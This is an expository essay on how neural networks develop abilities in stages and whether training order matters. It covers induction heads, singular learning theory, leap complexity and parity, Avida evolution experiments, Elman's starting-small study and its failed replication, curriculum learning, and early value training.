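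Small mathematical models suggest why the change is abrupt. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a reduced model with two adjustable quantities. Its loss landscape has a flat region, then a cliff, then another flat region, which matches the plateau, drop and plateau of the training curve. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a simplified transformer, the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length makes the wait about four times as long. This result predicts when an ability will appear, but only for a network simple enough to analyse completely.

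### Finding stages without knowing what to look for

Calculating excluded loss requires already knowing the five frequencies. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the study of unplanned stages mentioned earlier, used a measure that doesn't require this knowledge. The measure comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights give the same result.

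The theory's central idea is that a solution's success depends on its loss and on how much room surrounds it, meaning the volume of nearby settings with almost the same loss. Suppose a model has one weight *w*, whose best value is 0. If the loss is *w*², the values with a loss below 0.0001 cover a range 0.02 wide. If the loss is *w*⁴, the range is 0.2 wide, ten times as much. In general, the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within *ε* of the minimum shrinks roughly like *ε* to the power *λ*. The exponent *λ*, called the local learning coefficient, is ½ in the first case and ¼ in the second. A lower *λ* means more room and, in effect, a simpler solution.

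Bayesian inference considers all settings of the weights together and favours those that fit the data. After *n* examples it concentrates on the region with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

F = nL + λ log n

where *L* is the average loss there. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and a *λ* of 5, and solution B is more accurate but more complex, with 0.09 and 20. With few examples A wins, because the second term matters more. The first term grows faster, however, and B overtakes A at about 14,400 examples. The switch is sharp: leaving out smaller terms, the odds are about 25 to 1 for A at 14,000 examples and about 300 to 1 for B at 15,000. Gradual growth in the data has produced a sudden change of solution.

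Gradient descent moves a single setting of the weights, so the theory applies to it only by analogy. Hoogland and colleagues estimated *λ* at checkpoints throughout training and placed a boundary wherever the curve levelled off. In a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters they found five stages:

| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model predicts the next token from the current one alone |
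| 900–6,500 | It learns common short sequences and starts to use word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that look at the previous token form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

The heads that later made up the induction mechanism began to work together during the second stage, before this was visible in the model's outputs or attention patterns. Preparation also preceded the visible ability in the arithmetic network.

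From about step 40,000, a second network, trained on regression problems, kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Its ordinary test would not have detected the decline. In both networks *λ* fell during some stages, which suggests that the network was becoming simpler. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics, in which solutions only become more complex, does not explain these decreases.

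Researchers call this approach developmental interpretability, the study of a network's structure through how it forms. The link between *λ* and structure is so far only a correlation. Hoogland and colleagues expect transitions to be more gradual in larger models and the method to detect only the biggest transitions.

Separate evidence suggests that larger language models learn simple patterns first. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested checkpoints of the Pythia models on artificial text that preserved only the frequencies of single tokens or of neighbouring pairs. The models got better at predicting this text, then worse, and then improved past their earlier best. The early gain is consistent with models relying on simple frequencies, and the decline with models moving on to longer patterns. The late recovery came from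 in-context learning.

### Warning of the next ability

Smaller models can give developers some warning of what the next stage of training will bring. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took models that scored no better than chance on a task and gave them extra training on it. This shifts the point at which the ability emerges towards smaller models, and more extra training shifts it further. By varying the amount of extra training and fitting a curve to the results, the researchers could estimate the scale at which models would begin to succeed without it. On four standard tests, the method in some cases correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computing would succeed.

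A fourfold margin is useful to a developer who enlarges a model in modest steps, but it is short for larger jumps. PaLM, the first model known to pass the Word in Context test, used five times as much computing as the largest model that had failed it. The method also requires someone to have thought of the task. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, still describes such abilities as hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models.

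Developers can also use earlier checkpoints to forecast when a new model will gain a familiar ability. If the ability appears when the general training loss falls below a known level, they can estimate when the new model will reach that level, because the loss is predictable. But they can learn the level only from a model that has already crossed it, so this method can't forecast an ability that no model has yet shown.

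Internal measures can show progress that test scores miss, but they seldom predict when an ability will appear. Nanda and colleagues say they could not have used their measures to predict when their network would generalize. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism, then apply them to earlier checkpoints. A developer who has watched one model acquire an ability could use these measures on its successor, if the successor builds the ability in the same way. The local learning coefficient doesn't require a finished mechanism, but it can only indicate that something has changed and doesn't identify the change.

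Developers can make ordinary testing much more sensitive in the meantime. Partial credit reveals gains that all-or-nothing scores hide. Where only complete success matters, sensitivity depends on the number of attempts. A developer needs about 3,000 tries to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an ability that works once in a thousand tries. Tests should also include unusual inputs, given how the regression network deteriorated. Checkpoints must be close together, because the change that Olsson and colleagues studied takes up perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of a large model's training and can easily fall between widely spaced tests.

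These results don't show how long a developer should wait on a plateau. The division network stayed near chance for 100,000 steps and then learned the rule. On another of Power and colleagues' tasks, computing *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the network memorized its examples just as well but did not generalize within the training budget, even when trained on 95 per cent of the answers.

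## When does a hard skill need easier skills first?

In the linear networks described earlier, the weak feature came after the strong one but did not depend on it. Gradient descent learns some other targets quickly if simpler ones come first, but may take thousands of times as long if they don't. The difference depends on whether a partly correct solution already lowers the loss.

### One variable at a time, or four at once

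Suppose a network receives 100 inputs, each randomly +1 or −1, and must learn a target that depends on only four of them, *z*₁ to *z*₄. Nobody tells the network which four they are. Here are two possible targets:

A = z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

B = z₁z₂z₃z₄

Only one of the 100 inputs, *z*₁, correlates with A on its own. A learner that has found *z*₁ can multiply it by each of the others in turn, and only the product with *z*₂ correlates with A. Two more rounds give *z*₃ and *z*₄. Someone searching by hand would check at most 100 + 99 + 98 + 97 = 394 candidates. B doesn't correlate with any single input or with the product of any two or three inputs. A guess with three of the four variables right therefore looks the same as a guess with none right, and there are 3,921,225 ways to choose four inputs from 100.

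The same difference between A and B appears under gradient descent, even though it doesn't work through a list of candidates. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) identified which targets a network can learn in the way it learns A. Any function of ±1 inputs is a weighted sum of products of inputs. The function has the merged-staircase property if these products can be ordered so that each one adds at most one new variable. A has this property, but B doesn't.

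Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended the idea to larger steps. For a given order, count the new variables that each product brings in and note the largest count. The leap complexity is the smallest such number that any order can achieve:

Leap = min over orders of max over i of |S_i \ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ S_(i−1))|

where *S_i* is the set of variables in the *i*-th product. The merged-staircase property is the case where the leap is 1. With *d* inputs, Abbe and colleagues expect training to take about *d* steps for a leap of 1 and about *d*^(leap − 1) for larger leaps, ignoring constants and logarithms. The table applies this to 100 inputs.

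| Target | New variables from each product | Leap | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 100 |
| z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 100 |
| z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 2, 2 | 2 | 100 |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 10,000 |
| z₅ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1, 4 | 4 | 1,000,000 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 4 | 1,000,000 |

An easy task can help without being a smaller version of the hard one. In the second row, the single variables help only because the network learns from them which variables the hard term uses. In the fifth row, the easy term involves a variable that the hard term doesn't use, so it doesn't reduce the number of training steps. A few well-chosen intermediate tasks can be enough. A product of eight variables would take about 10¹⁴ training steps alone, but adding the product of the first four to the target cuts this to about a million.

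The network learns the terms in order without the trainer having to present them that way. In one of Abbe and colleagues' simulations, the target function had 100 inputs and four nested products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables. The network learned the products from shortest to longest, with a plateau before each drop in the loss, and the largest leap took longest.

Only part of this theory has a proof. The 2022 paper proves that very wide two-layer networks can learn a target from a number of examples proportional to *d* only if the target has the merged-staircase property. It also proves that they can learn nearly all targets with this property from that many examples. The exceptions have specially balanced coefficients, such as certain symmetrical ones. The step counts for larger leaps are a conjecture about networks in general. Abbe and colleagues prove them for some functions of normally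 distributed inputs, and for a modified procedure that trains one layer at a time and limits the size of the weights. Their matching lower bounds apply to methods that use only noisy averages of the data, so they don't cover ordinary training, which uses individual examples. Their experiments with unmodified training agree with the conjecture.

### Parity

Target B is a parity, the product of a hidden set of ±1 inputs. It is −1 when an odd number of those inputs are −1, and +1 otherwise. Parity is the extreme case of a skill without easier parts, because the inputs in the set predict the answer no better than chance if even one of them is missing.

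Networks can still learn small parities. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained 15 kinds of network on parities of two, three or four variables hidden among up to 30 inputs. With a suitable learning rate, every kind learned the parity within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of its runs. For most, the error stayed at chance level for a long time and then fell rapidly.

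The timing of success suggests that the networks did not find the answer by blind search. A blind search is as likely to succeed on its first guess as on any later one, yet Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million runs. Runs that started from the same weights also finished at similar times, even when trained on different examples.

Small differences between the slopes explain this, because training amplifies them long before the answers improve. Suppose a single ReLU unit has all its weights at 1 and the hidden set has *k* variables. For a weight on one of these variables, the average slope depends on how well a majority vote of all the inputs predicts the product of the other *k* − 1. For any other weight, it depends on how well the vote predicts a product of *k* + 1 variables. The vote predicts longer products less well, so the weights on the hidden set have steeper slopes.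 With 101 inputs and a hidden set of two, the slopes are about 0.04 for those weights and 0.0004 for the rest. With a hidden set of four, they are about 0.0004 and 0.00001.

So parity does have intermediate states in the weights, but they don't show up in the network's score. Reaching them also takes a lot of training. Detecting a slope of 0.0004 amid the noise of individual examples takes on the order of six million examples, and each further variable in the hidden set multiplies the training needed by roughly the number of inputs. On that scaling, a parity of ten variables among 100 inputs would take about 10¹⁸ steps.

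Barak and colleagues prove that training succeeds for two-layer networks with particular starting weights and very large batches of examples. They also prove that, in an idealized network, the error stays at or above 49 per cent for nearly all of the training time. For the other networks they tested, the evidence is experimental.

The difficulty depends partly on the learning method. If the examples contain no errors, each one gives a linear equation about which inputs belong to the hidden set, and ordinary algebra can usually find the set from a little over 100 examples. Errors in even a small share of the examples make this method fail, and computer scientists believe that no fast method exists in that case. Failure by gradient descent therefore does not show that no method can learn a skill in a practical amount of time.

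Barak and colleagues also found that a deep network learned a parity when they trained all its layers together, but did no better than chance when they trained one layer at a time. This kind of staged training divides the network rather than the skill, and a layer may have nothing useful to learn until the layers above it can use its output.

### Adding the missing steps

A teacher can make parity easy by showing the network intermediate results. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) describes how to do this for a model that uses chain of thought, meaning it writes out its working before it answers. For a parity of eight variables, the model multiplies them in pairs to get four results, multiplies those in pairs to get two, and then multiplies the last two. Training scores each of the seven multiplications separately. With 100 inputs, there are about 186 billion ways to choose eight variables,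 but finding seven pairs one at a time means considering fewer than 40,000 choices.

Two theoretical results show how much training on intermediate results can help. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) shows that parities of half the inputs can be learned with labels for the intermediate results, in a number of training updates that grows only as a power of the number of inputs. Without those labels, the error almost always stays close to chance unless the number of updates grows exponentially. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that a simple transformer can learn any parity in a single update if training supplies the correct intermediate results.

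These labels have to come from someone who can already solve the problem. For long multiplication, schoolbooks contain many worked examples. But if nobody knows how to break an ability into steps, the trainer has to rely on whatever easier steps the task and the data already contain.

A network that is too shallow may be unable to use even a complete set of steps. In the staircases above, each step adds one variable. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, study hierarchical staircases, in which each new product combines a few earlier ones. With 64 inputs, the target might contain 32 products of two variables, 16 of four, 8 of eight, and so on, up to a single product of all 64. Because the products double in length at each level, there are only six levels.

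A network whose depth grows with the number of levels can learn such a target efficiently. Each layer multiplies products that earlier layers have found, keeps the results that occur in the target, and discards the rest so that the number of candidates stays manageable. Ren and colleagues also prove that a network of fixed depth, with smooth units and weights of limited size, cannot approximate some of these targets once the number of inputs is large enough, so no training method could find suitable weights for it.

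The positive half of the result comes from a setup quite different from current practice. Ren and colleagues' network has units designed to multiply their inputs, and their procedure trains one layer at a time and one weight at a time, setting small weights to zero. They leave open whether training all the layers together, as is usual, would work as well.

### Digital organisms

Evolution by mutation and selection also works by small changes. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* to test directly whether a hard skill needs rewards for easier ones. They studied digital organisms, which are short computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors inside a system called Avida. The programs compete for the processing time they need to run and reproduce. Each population started with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that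 could only copy itself.

Lenski and colleagues rewarded programs for performing nine logical operations on 32-bit strings. Performing one of the simplest operations doubled a program's supply of processing time. Performing the hardest, EQU, which compares two strings and outputs 1 wherever they agree and 0 wherever they differ, multiplied it by 32. The programs' only logical instruction was NAND, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise outputs 1. EQU requires at least five NANDs, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

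| Operations rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though each tried about 21 million different programs on average, compared with 12 million in the populations with every reward. They tried more because their programs were shorter and reproduced faster.

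No single simpler operation was essential for evolving EQU. The 360 populations in the middle row covered every combination of one or two withheld rewards from the eight simpler operations, and EQU evolved at least once under each combination. In the fully rewarded populations, the immediate parents of the 23 programs that first performed EQU typically performed seven of the eight simpler operations, and each operation was missing from at least one parent. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a hard skill without knowing the exact route, because a broad set of related rewards worked even when one or two were missing.

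Some of the steps were harmful when they appeared. In the population that Lenski and colleagues traced most closely, EQU arose at the 111th genetic change from the ancestor. The 110th had destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and more than halved its expected rate of reproduction. When the researchers reversed that change in the first program with EQU, the program lost EQU. Reversing a harmful change also eliminated EQU in two other populations. A large population can sometimes keep a few damaged programs long enough for the next mutation to make up for the damage. Gradient descent adjusts a single network to reduce its error, so apart from noise and overlarge steps it has no way to accept a large temporary drop in performance.

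In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU also destroyed at least one simpler operation. The closely traced population later recovered, and by its 306th change it performed all nine operations, each of which still earned a reward. A neural network gets no such reward for recovering an old skill if the trainer has stopped testing it.

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex function, EQU, that simpler useful functions could support. They replied that evolutionary theory requires complex functions to build on simpler useful ones, and that EQU never appeared when the simpler functions went unrewarded. This is a sound defence of the theory, but it leaves open how often hard skills have useful simpler relatives, since the experimenters chose a skill that did.

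### Steps that don't look like the goal

The Avida experiment rewarded operations that its designers could recognize as simpler relatives of EQU. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who study evolutionary search, have argued that the useful steps towards an ambitious goal often don't resemble it, so rewarding resemblance can be counterproductive. For example, a robot rewarded for getting closer to the exit of a maze may settle in a dead end near the exit and never take the long way round. Lehman and Stanley call such an objective deceptive. Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards behaviour that differs from anything tried before.

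One of Lehman and Stanley's main examples is Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small neural network produced each picture by computing the colour of every point from its position. A visitor looked at 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents of the next generation. The site set no target, so a visitor whose egg picture happened to mutate into something like a teapot could start breeding teapots. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), which Lehman and Stanley co-wrote, reports that visitors found thousands of interesting pictures this way, although most networks of this kind produce only shapeless blobs.

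Picbreeder is weaker evidence for search without goals than it first appears, because people chose which images to breed from. People are good at spotting symmetry and shapes that might become something, and an automatic measure of novelty lacks that judgement. Picbreeder still shows that a trainer who rewards only resemblance to the final goal can miss good routes to it. This matters for AGI because nobody knows what a half-built general intelligence should look like.

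Kumar and colleagues use Picbreeder to further argue that the route by which a network is developed affects its internal structure, even when its outputs are the same. They took a network that visitors had bred to draw a skull and rebuilt it in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained another network of the same design, starting from random weights, to reproduce the picture by gradient descent. The two networks drew skulls that looked the same, but in very different ways.

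In the bred network, symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate units dealt with features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight could make the mouth taller or close an eye. The trained network built the two sides of the face separately and didn't represent the symmetry until its last layer. Changing its weights only distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because several disconnected mechanisms handle one idea, and entangled because changing one thing disturbs others that should be independent.

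Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the order of learning. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like faces, and they looked like faces before they looked like skulls, so each stage inherited the structure of the one before. The trained network learned the finished picture directly. They suspect that something similar happens in language models, which are trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. If a model needs addition for calculus before it has learned to add properly, it may develop makeshift arithmetic that it uses only for calculus. Later improvements in its general arithmetic would then not improve its calculus.

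If Kumar and colleagues are right, passing a test at the end of each stage is not enough, because a badly organized skill may be a poor foundation for the next one. Their evidence from language models is suggestive. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but said that three chickens, two ducks and four geese made ten animals. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but the researchers point out that its developers may have either fixed the underlying fault or only hidden it by training on more examples.

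The skull comparison leaves the cause uncertain. The two networks differed in the order of learning, but also in the search method, in whether the network grew along the way and in whether a person guided it. An organized network had also already produced the picture, which favours the bred network. In an earlier experiment that Kumar and colleagues describe, researchers used the same evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, and it produced larger and more cumbersome networks than the originals. This is some evidence that the fixed target was a cause and that gradient descent was not the only one.

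A bad start is also not always permanent. Nanda and colleagues' arithmetic network eventually replaced its memorized answers with one general method. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might unify a fractured network in a similar way, though they expect late repairs to take a lot of resources. They doubt that anyone could work out the best order for everything a language model has to learn.

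### Do real skills have staircases?

Some digits of a multiplication are easier to get than others. In 47 × 36 = 1,692, the final 2 depends only on the 7 and the 6. The 4 and the 3 give a rough size for the answer, which is often enough to get its first digit. The 9 is harder because it depends on all four digits and a carry, though written working divides it into smaller sums. A network that gets credit for each digit can therefore learn the first and last digits before the middle ones. This fits the steady gains that Schaeffer and colleagues found in language models when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers.

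Text prediction also rewards many small skills, such as knowing which words are common and which words follow which. In Hoogland and colleagues' small language model, previous-token heads formed before the induction heads that rely on them, as we would expect if models learn harder skills by building on easier ones. But to show that the previous-token heads were necessary, researchers would have to block them and see whether induction heads still appeared.

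Training on a broad range of data may help for the same reason. In the leap theory, adding easy terms to a target can greatly reduce the training needed to learn a hard term, provided the easy terms share variables with it. A large body of text contains both simple and difficult sums, and both plain descriptions and long arguments, so it may supply many of the easier steps without anyone arranging them.

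The theory may also exaggerate the difficulty of real tasks. Its inputs are independent, whereas words and pixels are strongly related to their neighbours. Barak and colleagues cite several results in which networks learn parities efficiently once the inputs have a favourable structure, because partial solutions then give some signal. The clearest practical examples of problems without easier intermediate steps are artificial. Cryptographers have based several codes on noisy parities because they believe no efficient method can learn them.

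The definition of AGI gives another reason to expect that hard skills can be learned through easier ones. People have learned every skill it requires, from limited experience and in less than a lifetime, which they could hardly have done if each skill required a blind search over dozens of variables. But this shows only that a route exists for human learners. A child may start with abilities that evolution supplied, and a network with random weights may have no easy way to acquire them.

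Barak and colleagues leave open how far natural tasks, such as understanding language or writing programs, contain parts that resemble parity. One way to find out would be to repeat the Avida comparison on a language model, by removing examples of simpler, related skills from its training data and checking whether the harder skill still appears. For arithmetic, that would mean removing prices, dates, recipes and sports scores as well as sums, since any of them might teach a model something about numbers.

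## Does it matter in what order a model is taught?

Even when a training set contains every easier step towards a hard skill, the trainer still has to decide whether to present the easy examples first or mix them with the hard ones. Schools teach easy material first. The evidence on whether this helps neural networks is mixed, and much of the debate goes back to a small network that learned an artificial language.

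### Starting small

Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, trained a network to read sentences one word at a time and predict the next word. The sentences came from a fragment of English in which verbs agreed with their subjects, some verbs needed an object and others could not take one, and relative clauses could be nested. To predict "see" rather than "sees" in a typical sentence such as "boys who chase dogs see girls", the network had to remember across the relative clause that the subject, "boys", was plural. Its only memory was a copy of its internal state after the previous word, which it received along with the next word.

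When Elman trained the network on the full language from the beginning, it failed even on its training sentences. It sometimes got the main verb right after a long intervening clause but got the verb inside that clause wrong, even though that verb was next to its subject. He then tried two ways of making the early part of training easier, each in five phases.

| Phase | First method: share of sentences with relative clauses | Second method: words read before Elman wiped the memory |
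|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3–4 |
| 2 | 25% | 4–5 |
| 3 | 50% | 5–6 |
| 4 | 75% | 6–7 |
| 5 | 100% | no wiping |

The first method worked, and the network also did well on new sentences. But children hear complicated sentences from the start, so Elman did not think this method was a good model of how they learn. In the second method, the language stayed the same throughout and the network's memory grew, as a child's does. The first phase took 12 passes through the data instead of five, but the final result was just as good.

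Elman's explanation covers both methods. A network that can hold only three or four words in memory effectively sees short sentences and fragments. These are enough to teach it the difference between nouns and verbs, singular and plural, and verbs with and without objects. Once the weights encode those distinctions, later training can reach fewer wrong solutions. In the full language, the same distinctions interact over long distances, and the network trained on it from the start found a solution that was only roughly right. Elman concluded that a child's limited memory may help with learning language, and that some problems may be solvable only by a learner that starts small.

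### The failed replication

Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, repeated the first method with a similar network and got the opposite result. They made the language more realistic by restricting who could do what. For example, only people could walk another creature, and it had to be a dog. They trained 240 networks on six versions of the language. Half the networks trained from the start on the final mixture, in which 75 per cent of sentences had relative clauses. The other half began with simple sentences and worked up to that mixture over the same total number of passes.

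The networks that started with the full mixture did better overall, and working up from simple sentences was not better in any of the six versions. On the version closest to Elman's, the full-mixture networks' average error fell from 2.6 before training to 0.024, so they had clearly learned the language.

Rohde and Plaut argue that recurrent networks learn short-range patterns first anyway, and use them to find longer ones. Language makes this easier because the words between two related words usually carry hints about the relationship. In Elman's sentence, "chase" is also plural, so it repeats the information the network needs for "see". A network trained first on only simple sentences may develop an internal scheme that suits them and then have to rebuild it for complex ones.

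Rohde and Plaut had difficulty finding a case where starting small helped. It cut the error from 0.105 to 0.064 when every sentence had a relative clause and the clauses had no connection with the main sentence, not even agreement in number. The network then had to carry information across words that gave no clue to it, which Rohde and Plaut consider unlike natural language. Leap complexity may explain such mixed results, since easy examples should help most when the full task gives a learner no partial signal.

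Elman's settings may explain why his network failed on the full language. According to Rohde and Plaut, its weights started within 0.001 of zero, while theirs started between −1 and 1. Such small weights put a network close to a saddle point, so Elman's network may have spent much of its training on a plateau. When Rohde and Plaut adopted similar settings, the squared error on the full language rose from 0.0042 to 0.088. Starting with simple sentences under these settings raised it further, to 0.107, so the settings do not explain why starting small worked for Elman.

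Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, found that a network didn't need to start with either simplified input or limited memory. Both restrictions became a hindrance as the language became more like English. This undermines Elman's claim that a learner must start small to master such a language, though it doesn't show that starting small never helps.

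### Curricula for images

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, gave a general definition of a curriculum. Let *P*(*z*) be the probability of example *z* in the data that the network must finally master, and let *λ* rise from 0 to 1 during training. At each point the network trains on examples drawn with probability

Q_λ(z) ∝ W_λ(z) P(z)

where the weight *W* given to an example never falls and reaches 1 for every example at the end. The variety of the examples must also increase. A curriculum in this sense adds hard examples without dropping the easy ones. Elman's staged sentences don't qualify, because the simple ones had disappeared by the last phase, although their grammar survived inside the complex ones.

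Bengio and colleagues suspected that a curriculum works like smoothing the loss landscape, which removes small local minima so that gradient descent can find the main valley before the detail is restored. They tested this on a network with three hidden layers that sorted pictures into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The easy pictures showed only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Networks did best when they spent the first 128 of 256 training passes on the easy pictures, then switched to the harder ones. Networks trained on both sets mixed together did significantly worse, so the benefit did not come simply from seeing more pictures.

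A much larger test found almost no benefit from ordering the images under ordinary conditions. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 networks on four collections of photographs. They scored each image's difficulty by how reliably networks that had not trained on it could classify it. Training began with part of a collection and added the rest on one of 180 schedules, with the easiest images first, the hardest first, or in random order.

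Among 180 schedules, some will beat an average run by luck. Wu and colleagues therefore ran ordinary training 540 times and compared the best of the curricula with the best of these runs. In that comparison, no order had a statistically significant advantage. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, random order had the best average result.

One reason may be that networks tend to learn examples in a particular order even without a curriculum. Wu and colleagues compared 142 combinations of network design and training method, and found that networks of similar design learned the images in much the same order. Presenting easy images first hardly changed that order, but presenting hard ones first did. Rohde and Plaut had made a similar point about sentences, and the linear networks that Saxe and colleagues analysed also learn strong patterns before weak ones on their own.

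### Short budgets and bad labels

Easy-first training helped in Wu and colleagues' experiments when training time was limited. With 17,600 training steps, or about 50 passes through the images, it made no difference. It helped at 1,760 steps and helped more at 352, which is a single pass. At 352 steps, training on a growing set of images added in random order also beat ordinary training, so part of the gain came from starting with fewer images and repeating them.

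In the two-weight model, a large early advantage can vanish with more training. Suppose the target is 1. The product of the weights starts at 0.001 in one copy of the model, and a round of easy lessons has raised it to 0.1 in another. At *t* = 2 the product is 0.86 in the prepared copy and only 0.05 in the other. By *t* = 8 both are above 0.999. A trainer who stopped at *t* = 2 would think the easy lessons were indispensable. The comparison also leaves out the training spent on the easy lessons, which a fair test has to count.

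Easy-first training also helped when Wu and colleagues scrambled between 20 and 80 per cent of the labels, and here it beat the other methods by a wide margin. But the best schedules at 20 and 60 per cent never used the mislabelled images. A wrongly labelled image looks difficult, so sorting by difficulty puts it last, and a slow enough schedule never reaches it. This is a good way to clean data but weak evidence that order matters. Bengio and colleagues had seen the same effect without any ordering. When they trained a simple classifier on 50 examples, using only examples on the correct side of the ideal boundary reduced its error from 17.1 to 16.3 per cent.

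A curriculum can sometimes bring a lasting gain as well. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (2024), a theoretical study, analyses a network that must learn which few directions in its input carry information. It finds that easy examples make those directions stand out, so training reaches the best solution from a much wider range of starting weights. A network with many units is more likely to have at least one with good starting weights, which may be why large networks seem to gain less from a curriculum.

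### Early damage

Some early training does harm that later training fails to repair. Alessandro Achille and colleagues found that image-classifying networks trained only on blurred pictures at first remained worse at the task even after further training on sharp ones. Starting with upside-down pictures left no such lasting deficit, probably because those pictures still contain the fine detail from which a network can learn to detect edges and textures, whereas blurring removes it.

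In biology, a critical period is a window in which early experience has lasting effects, and people seem to have one for language. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) explains that a second language becomes harder to learn after early childhood, but nobody knows whether this is because the brain matures on a fixed timetable or because experience itself stabilizes the brain's connections.

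Elman had described how learning alone could make a network rigid. The units in his network had an S-shaped response between 0 and 1, and the size of a weight change depended on the slope of that curve as well as on the error. For a response *y* the slope is *y*(1 − *y*), which is 0.25 at the midpoint and about 0.01 at 0.99, so the same error changes the weights about 1/25 as much once a unit responds strongly. Units begin near the midpoint and move towards the extremes as the weights grow, whether or not what they have learned is right. Many current networks use units whose response does not level off at high values, so this cause applies less to them.

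Elman also gave a case in which starting small fails. The exclusive-or function takes two inputs and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It differs from the ordinary "or" function only when both inputs are 1. If a trainer holds back that case, the network typically learns "or" from the other three and, according to Elman, cannot adjust when the trainer later adds the fourth.

A builder therefore can't count on fixing a faulty early stage by adding more training at the end. It is safer to keep checkpoints and return to one from before the fault, although repeating the later stages may take a lot of compute. Including a few examples of the full task in every early stage would also guard against the exclusive-or mistake. Elman also suggested making the early data noisier so that the network doesn't settle on a solution too soon.

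Lasting damage isn't inevitable, however. When Wu and colleagues trained networks for the usual length of time, those that began with the hardest photographs, which were difficult but intact, finished about as well as the rest.

### Ordering text for language models

Wu and colleagues worked only with images, and they warn against extending their conclusions to very different tasks. They also point out that developers usually train large language models on too much text to go through repeatedly, and that this text is far less clean than a standard image collection. Those are the two conditions under which easy-first training helped. They cite GPT-3 and Google's T5 as models trained with curricula, but by this they mean that the developers drew more heavily on some sources than others, which affects the mix of training text rather than its order.

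Ordering text by difficulty requires deciding what makes it difficult. The blog post *Curriculum Learning* describes three measures that Elgaar and colleagues used for pretraining in 2026: the age at which people learn the words, how common the words are, and how varied the verbs are. Earlier attempts with similar linguistic measures produced no compelling evidence of better scores on GLUE, a standard set of language tests. But *Beyond Shallow Heuristics* (Toborek, Müller and colleagues, 2025) concludes that human intuition about linguistic difficulty can guide the order of pretraining. Both results could be right, because a person can recognise that a text is hard to follow even when its words are short and common, a difficulty that word counts miss.

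Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025) also revive Elman's idea of growing memory in *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*. They start from the fact that language models learn language far less efficiently than people do. Their method restricts a model's working memory early in training and then relaxes the restriction exponentially. Rohde and Plaut's results suggest that any such method should have to beat a model with full memory whose settings were tuned just as carefully.

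### Teaching values from the start

Developers mostly teach a language model how to behave after it has acquired its knowledge and skills. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) criticize this approach as superficial and propose building in values from the start of training. They would rewrite the training text in the first person, present information as lived experience, add simulated social interactions, and arrange the material so that later parts build on earlier ones. They expect this to make knowledge, skills and values much harder to separate.

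That expectation is the important part of the proposal, and it assumes the same persistence that makes early damage hard to repair. If early lessons last, early mistakes about values will last too, and a developer who discovers one late may have to start again.

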